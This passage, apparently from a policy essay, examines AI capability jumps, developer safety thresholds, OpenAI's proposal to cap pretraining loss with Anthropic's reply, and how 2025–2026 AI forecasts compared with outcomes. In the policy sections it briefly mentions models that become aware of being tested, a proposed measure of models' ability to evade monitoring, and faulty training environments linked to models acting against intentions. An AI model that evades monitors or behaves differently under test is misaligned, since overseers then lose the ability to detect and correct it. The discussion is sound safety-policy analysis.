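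Anthropic also set a margin by designing its tests to give a warning while a model still had only a sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous one. A model just below the warning level at one test could have up to four times as much effective compute by the next, which would still leave it a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level. But Davidson and colleagues had found techniques equivalent to increasing training compute 5 or even 20 times. If such a technique were discovered between two tests, it could use up most or all of the margin.

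All three companies have since rewritten their policies. Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. The company now publishes Risk Reports, and the second covers February to July 2026. A time horizon that doubles every 3.5 months would more than triple in the six months between reports, so they are too infrequent to serve as the main warning.

In the European Union, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Its chapter on safety, which applies to the most capable models, contains several duties that bear directly on jumps:

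- **Trigger points:** The company must define when it will run lighter tests over a model's whole life, for example by time, training computation or stage of development.
- **Forecasts:** The company must define levels of risk and estimate when it expects to have a model beyond the highest level it has reached so far. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties.
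- **Safety margins:** The company's criteria for acceptable risk must allow for weak elicitation, later gains in capability and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past.
- **Open-ended testing:** Evaluations must include a search for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties.

The Code also lists trend forecasts and expert panels among the sources that companies can use. The duty to forecast is the most unusual, because a company that has written down a date can later check how far off that date was. But the Code lets each company choose its test intervals and the size of its margin. Companies send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and do not have to publish them in full, so outsiders may never be able to score the forecasts.

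### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for when AI dramatically speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI's automation of the research rather than, say, faster growth in computing power.

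In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably but put the gain at less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

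In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is probably the threshold that Cotra describes, since both discussions depend on a factor of two.

In the same week, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted evidence, thought the company had already crossed it. People who knew the rule well therefore disagreed about whether the threshold had been met.

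Better data would not fully settle this, because the rule does not specify how to treat uncertainty. METR's later estimate from Anthropic's capability index was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had crossed the threshold if the rule requires only that the interval include 2, but not if it requires a best estimate of 2. The baseline is also open to argument, because the rule depends on how long a fast period must last to count as "sustained". The phrase "observe or expect" also leaves unclear whether a company that expects to reach a factor of two next spring already meets the condition.

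A more precise rule might read: "If the upper end of the 95% interval for growth in our capability index reaches twice the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, the board will decide within 30 days whether to pause internal use of the model." People could still object to the index or the dates, but they would have to do so before the result came in.

A warning threshold also needs to use a measure that changes early. Cotra points out that total progress depends on computing power as well as research, and that research depends on experiments as well as labour. Suppose that half of all progress comes from better methods, and that researchers find them at a rate proportional to the square root of their labour. Doubling total progress then requires methods to improve three times as fast, which takes nine times as much labour. If AI doubles the researchers' effective labour, methods improve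 1.4 times as fast and total progress rises by only about 20%. A threshold based on labour would therefore give a much earlier warning than one based on total progress. However, companies tend to measure how much AI speeds up researchers' work by asking staff, and METR has found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

METR also did not give its verdict on the July models until 5 November, nearly four months later. A developer that waited for an outside verdict before responding would have used up most of a five-month allowance.

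### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

Tests and thresholds for particular skills do not cover abilities that nobody has thought of. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies use pretraining loss, which might cover such abilities, as a shared safety measure. His reason is that, in his view, most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a vast amount of text.

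In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes a passage explaining how this would work. Companies would agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to go past it until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. One possible milestone is a replacement for today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Companies would then agree on the next limit and milestone.

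Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss on OpenAI's test falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be and warns that perhaps nobody is testing for them. Pachocki also expects models to become more aware of when they are being tested. A limit on loss avoids both problems because it can be set without naming a skill and does not depend on the model's cooperation in a test.

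The window is narrow because loss would fall from 0.70 to 0.68 in about seven weeks at the rate since February 2026 (0.156 a year). At the earlier rate, it would have taken eleven months. A company that needed five months to prepare would have to start when its loss was about 0.765 to be ready by 0.70.

Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the post the company's most important publication in a while, and that Cotra welcomed loss as a natural measure for such limits. It also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The limit could therefore be far too high or far too low.

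A common limit also requires a common unit of measurement. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the average loss per token. Anthropic could therefore reach the limit first with a model that predicts text no better than OpenAI's. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference. OpenAI employees replied that such adjustments were easy and that the company had not yet made a specific proposal.

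### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that using it as a limit has three drawbacks. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes them.

Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also scored lower on Anthropic's capability index (137 against 149). A rule against models below a certain loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

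Kaplan also argues that companies could easily game the limit by changing the training in a way that raises the loss without making the model worse. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most other measures, except by deliberately worsening a model's predictions on a particular set of text. An outside body could prevent that by keeping the test text secret, but it would still miss a change in training that raised the loss on all text.

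The third problem is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely than pretraining to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks and graders, and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

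Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A company would then have to stop at whichever limit it reached first. A loss limit set between o3 and GPT-4.5 would have stopped GPT-4.5, and a capability limit of 140 would have stopped o3. But the added measures have the same weaknesses as other tests. Capability scores depend on benchmarks that are becoming too easy for models, and the dispute over Anthropic's threshold shows how hard it is to agree on how much AI speeds up research.

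Limits on models could cause a jump. Lorica notes Anthropic's warning that companies could use a pause to find better ways to train. If methods became three times as efficient during a one-year pause, the first training run afterwards would get the threefold gain all at once. In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman raises the same problem and prefers limits on computing power, which could slow research on training methods as well as training itself.

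## How well past forecasts of AI capabilities have done

Enough forecasting questions about AI in 2025 and 2026 have now been resolved to compare forecasts with outcomes. Most forecasters underestimated progress, though they were much more accurate on some questions than on others, and a few prominent people overestimated it.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Todd, who writes about AI, had his own forecasts on record because he joined LEAP in August 2025. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

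FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of unpublished and very hard mathematics problems, provides the clearest figures. The best score was 19% when LEAP asked about it in the summer of 2025. Murphy and colleagues report these median forecasts:

| By the end of | Public | Experts | Typical expert's 25th to 75th percentiles | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 27% | 31% | 23% to 41% | 41% |
| 2027 | 38% | 55% | 38% to 70% | 94% by September 2026 |
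| 2030 | 50% | 75% | 52% to 93% | |

The forecasts for 2025 missed only mildly, as the result was still just inside the typical expert's middle range. The bigger miss came in 2026, when the score passed a level that the typical expert had given only a 25% chance of being exceeded by 2030. Todd says that he forecast 32% by the end of 2026 and that this was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. But LEAP asked about 2025, 2027 and 2030, so he may have meant the end of 2025, in which case his forecast was only about nine points too low.

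Forecasts of METR's time horizon were also low. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public how long a task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. AI had passed the public's forecast and come within about 20 minutes of the median expert's, with more than seven months left in the year.

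Extending the trend would have given a higher forecast than the experts' 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. At the 131-day doubling time METR had estimated in January, 1.5 hours in April would become 5.8 hours by the end of December. Todd forecast 6 hours, and in October he thought this was on track.

Superforecasters even underestimated AI at forecasting. In LEAP's February 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a forecasting test, by 2028, and other groups were less optimistic about AI (Good Judgment, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*). The Forecasting Research Institute estimates that AI had already matched that score by July 2026, though Good Judgment disputes this. But in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) now thinks the best models are close to the best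 people, a year after writing that they could not compete.

### The miss in mathematics

In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. The median a year earlier was about 2050, though a four-year shift could be noise. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, 28 years before the 2054 estimate. Brune and van Erven (2026), in *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands*, also list the Navier–Stokes problems, which concern the equations of fluid flow, among those resolved with AI's help in 2026. Todd dates AI's solution of that Millennium Prize problem to September.

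In August and September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public how likely AI was to solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem (*Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The other groups mostly agreed. Todd gave 7% for 2027, which he now calls "woefully off".

A single event can't show that a 10% forecast was wrong, because such events should happen one time in ten. It still counts against the forecasters, whose Brier score on this question would be 0.81, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast. The broader run of results in 2026 is stronger evidence. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses to OpenAI's announcement that month.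 One of them, Tim Santens, had considered one result "complete science fiction".

LEAP's question requires a report from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, and this rule could still affect the official score. If the institute has not reported a solution by the end of 2027, the answer for that date will be no.

A few people did expect something like this. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the prize problems, perhaps within a year and a half. It later emerged that he meant Navier–Stokes, which a rival, OpenAI, solved 20 months after he spoke. LEAP's more optimistic panellists often cited his statement. At least one of the less optimistic panellists preferred the view of the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious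 about those problems.

### The 2022 tournament and the biorisk study

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) tests forecasts over a longer period. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the forecasts on those questions. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI later achieved.

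| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times as much probability. Multiplying the four ratios gives a factor of about 65 in favour of the experts' forecasts, but this exaggerates their advantage. All four results had the same cause, better language models, so they amount to little more than one or two independent tests.

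Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate. Both groups were far too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. In 2024, machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median didn't beat the formula either. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which favored the formula.

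In biology, forecasters misjudged what AI could already do. For a study published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) surveyed 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters. Most of the experts thought AI would not reach a certain level of biological skill before 2030, but models had already reached it in early 2025. In the later laboratory trial that Parry, Williams and colleagues describe, people made the opposite mistake, expecting models to help beginners more than they did. Both errors are understandable if a model can be very good at answering questions about laboratory work without being much help to a novice doing the work.

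### A survey that got most benchmarks right

Some forecasters did well. Around the beginning of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked its readers to forecast AI progress in the year ahead, and 421 answered. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
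| RE-Bench (AI research; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

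The starting values include the results of OpenAI's o3, which came out while the survey was being prepared. Some respondents saw older figures.

The AI Digest's readers were more accurate about FrontierMath than LEAP's experts, who answered about half a year later. This may be partly because LEAP showed its panel a starting score of 19%, from Epoch AI's own tests, while the readers could see the 24% that o3 had reached. The readers also expected unusually fast progress, with half predicting that machines would do every human task better and more cheaply by 2030. That doesn't explain their accuracy, because the half who gave later dates forecast the year's results slightly better, though not by a statistically significant margin.

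Respondents did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Their reasons suggest that many doubted models could help non-experts much. Some also thought companies would be reluctant to report alarming results, which may have lowered the Cybench forecasts too. The revenue forecasts were low mainly because people expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew nearly fivefold. The forecasts also started from a figure that was several months old.

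### AI 2027, graded by its authors

Scenarios are harder to score because they describe one course of events instead of giving probabilities. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, compared the pace of actual events with the pace the scenario predicted. If a quantity took ten months to rise as much as the scenario had it rise in six, its pace was 60%. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%. A preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%.

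In the scenario, a year of rapid self-improvement begins 21 months after publication and ends after about 33. If progress runs at 65% of the scenario's pace, those figures become 32 and 51 months, and the period would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would last from about August 2027 to the end of 2028.

Individual predictions varied widely around the average. OpenAI's revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months late. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. Progress on the time horizon was either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, depending on whether it is compared with the original published graph, which contained an error, or with the underlying model. The overall figure also depends on the method, and averaging all the predictions individually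 instead of by category gives 75% for February.

By November the same group thought AI was ahead of the scenario in one important respect, how much it was speeding up progress at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's report on the company that progress there was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, which put Anthropic five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of the group's own model. All the authors now think AI that can replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

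They reached no firm conclusions about why their model had been wrong. It may not have been very wrong, because METR's estimate was uncertain. If the total speedup was only 1.3, the low end of what METR thought plausible, most of the surprise would disappear.

### Forecasts that came too early

Bold public predictions often fail on time. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows 12 of the best-known ones, of which five had been settled by August. The only success was AI winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four failures were:

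- Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
- Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

Graders have reached different verdicts on two very similar predictions about AI agents. *AI 2027* predicted that in 2025 AI systems would function "more like employees", and Lifland and Kokotajlo graded that passage as fairly accurate. Both verdicts are defensible because there is no agreed measure, such as the share of companies paying for an agent that works unsupervised for a day.

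Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to 18 months. Hassabis's remark about the Millennium Prize fits this rule. Hinton's claim about radiologists fits it much less well, perhaps because replacing a profession depends on hospitals and regulators as well as on what a model can detect in a scan.

AI's effects on the economy and society have generally come more slowly than gains in capability. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Revenue is the main exception. Superforecasters expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach an annual rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it reached $100 billion by July. But Todd's median forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion by the end of the year, may be too high.

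Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same divide in a 2021 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and agents. He also predicted a larger surge of AI propaganda than occurred, and an internet split into ideological camps, which did not happen. *AI 2027* likewise predicted that China would merge its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but they still compete.

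Forecasters who have learned that AI moves fast can still overestimate its progress. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* used Anthropic's capability index to predict that Mythos Preview would have an 80% time horizon of about 6 hours, nearly twice what METR measured.

### Why early surprises dominate the scores

Scoring forecasts today overstates how often AI achievements arrive early, because achievements that have not happened yet tend to be left out. Suppose a panel considers 100 possible achievements and gives each a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by 2035. If the panel is perfectly calibrated, ten will have happened by the end of 2026. A reviewer who ignores the 90 questions that are still open will see only ten achievements, all about nine years ahead of the median date, and wrongly conclude that the panel expected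 progress to be much too slow.

This can be fixed by comparing the number of events that have happened with the number expected by the same date. Here both numbers are ten, so the panel did well.

This bias affects the Olympiad gold medal, the Millennium Prize problems and the biology threshold, because each could be settled early but not late. It does not affect the FrontierMath forecasts for the end of 2025 or the AI Digest survey, which asked for values on a fixed date. Those results still lean towards underestimation, but much less strongly.

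On some slower-moving questions, such as transport and employment, LEAP's panel may turn out to have overestimated AI's effects, but it is too early to tell. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 7% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027 and 20% in 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. The median expert also expected white-collar employment to grow only 2% by the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend continued.

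The AI Forecast Ledger probably has the opposite bias. It covers the most attention-grabbing predictions, and those with short deadlines can be checked first, so its early results consist mostly of rash claims.

### Three mistakes behind the slow forecasts

Forecasts can go wrong by treating an S-shaped curve as a straight line. Todd says he did not fully appreciate that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. This matters a lot on FrontierMath, where the best score was 1% in June 2024 and 19% in April 2025. The table extends a straight line through those two scores, and another through their odds.

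| Method | End of 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through the scores | 34% | 50% |
| Straight line through the odds | 77% | 98% |
| LEAP's median expert | 31% | About 40%, between the forecasts for 2025 and 2027 |
| Actual | 41% | 94% |

Extrapolating the odds gave a far better forecast for September 2026 than extrapolating the score in a straight line, but a far worse one for 2025. The 2025 forecast was probably worse because it started from a score of 1%, which depends on only a handful of problems. LEAP's experts expected slower progress than even the straight line, which reaches 77% by the end of 2027. Some wrote that the fastest part of the S-curve was over, but that was unlikely at a score of 19%, since a symmetrical S-curve is steepest at 50%.

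An S-curve's shape alone doesn't determine how fast a score will rise. Some AI Digest readers used the S-curve to argue for a quick rise on SWE-bench Verified, and their forecasts were too high. Going from 71.7% to 88% would have required the odds of solving a task to almost triple, but they rose by about two-thirds.

**Expecting a faster trend to revert.** In early 2025 it was unclear whether the acceleration of 2024 would last, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old pace and the new one. If the old pace was 8 points a year on a capability index and the new one is 15, the halfway forecast is 11.5 points a year. After two years, that forecast will be 7 points too low if the new pace lasts and 7 too high if the old one returns. A halfway forecast is reasonable when the forecaster has to give a single number, but giving both values with a probability for each is more informative,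 because neither pace would produce the halfway result. The seven-month doubling time implied by LEAP's experts suggests that many still expected a slowdown in spring 2026, when the faster trend was well over a year old.

**Some forecasters overestimated how much harder new discoveries would be for AI than exam problems.** AI reached 94% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems with known answers, and solved the Navier–Stokes problem in the same month. Todd had thought there might be a large gap between solving problems like FrontierMath's and having new insights, as had many of LEAP's more cautious panellists. One panellist, a mathematician, described language models as "linguistic pattern-replication machines" and doubted that they would ever excel at complex mathematics.

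A comment by the mathematician Roman Sauer, published in Proofs and Prompts, may help explain why the gap was small. Sauer writes that mathematicians are said to have only a few tricks, which they use again and again. He found one of his own in OpenAI's solutions to two nearly unrelated problems. If much original work consists of using a known method somewhere unexpected, a system that knows nearly all the methods has a large advantage. One mathematician's experience can't establish how common this is, and the same may not be true in sciences where new results require experiments.

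### Habits that did better

Extending the recent trend is a good starting point. It was hard to beat in the XPT, and it would have improved LEAP's forecast of time horizons. When extending a trend, forecasters should use odds for a score with a ceiling and logarithms for a quantity that doubles, and check how much the forecast changes if the trend is measured from a different starting date.

Combining many people's answers also helped, except with errors that they shared, such as the belief that Millennium Prize problems were decades away.

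Checking the current value before forecasting the next one also helps. The biology experts were wrong about the present, and the AI Digest's revenue figure was out of date before anyone answered. If a measure doubles every four months, using a four-month-old baseline makes the forecast half what it should be.

Forecasters should treat capabilities and their consequences as separate questions. Correctly predicting a coding score is little evidence that someone can predict employment or politics. The XPT also found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run dangers, so short-run accuracy doesn't show whose long-run forecasts to trust.

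Scoring past forecasts seems to improve later ones. Todd says he had corrected the mistakes about curves and trends by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. That is one person's account, and his estimate for Mythos Preview shows that the correction can go too far.

### How many of the surprises were jumps

Few of these surprises were clearly jumps. In METR's measurements, Mythos Preview roughly doubled the 80% time horizon in one release, but that is only about four months of progress at the usual pace. A Google DeepMind system missed gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by one point in 2024, so the gold medal a year later was a small step, even though forecasters in 2022 had thought it very unlikely. AI systems had already reached the biology threshold, but most of the experts did not know this.

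FrontierMath is harder to classify. The odds rose about 23-fold between June 2024 and April 2025, only threefold over the rest of 2025, and another 23-fold by September 2026. The latest rise looks like a sharp acceleration compared with late 2025, but like part of an uneven, very fast trend when compared with the whole record.

Research mathematics has no scale for measuring the size of a jump. AI progressed from the Olympiad medal to the Jacobian conjecture, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis in 16 months. The intermediate steps suggest an acceleration rather than a single leap, but each step was enormous to anyone who had expected the final one in 2054.

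The best candidate for a jump in 2026 is Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits for real software, and none of the questions scored here covered it. The closest question was about Cybench, a hacking test, and the AI Digest's readers had already underestimated the 2025 score on that test by 20 points.
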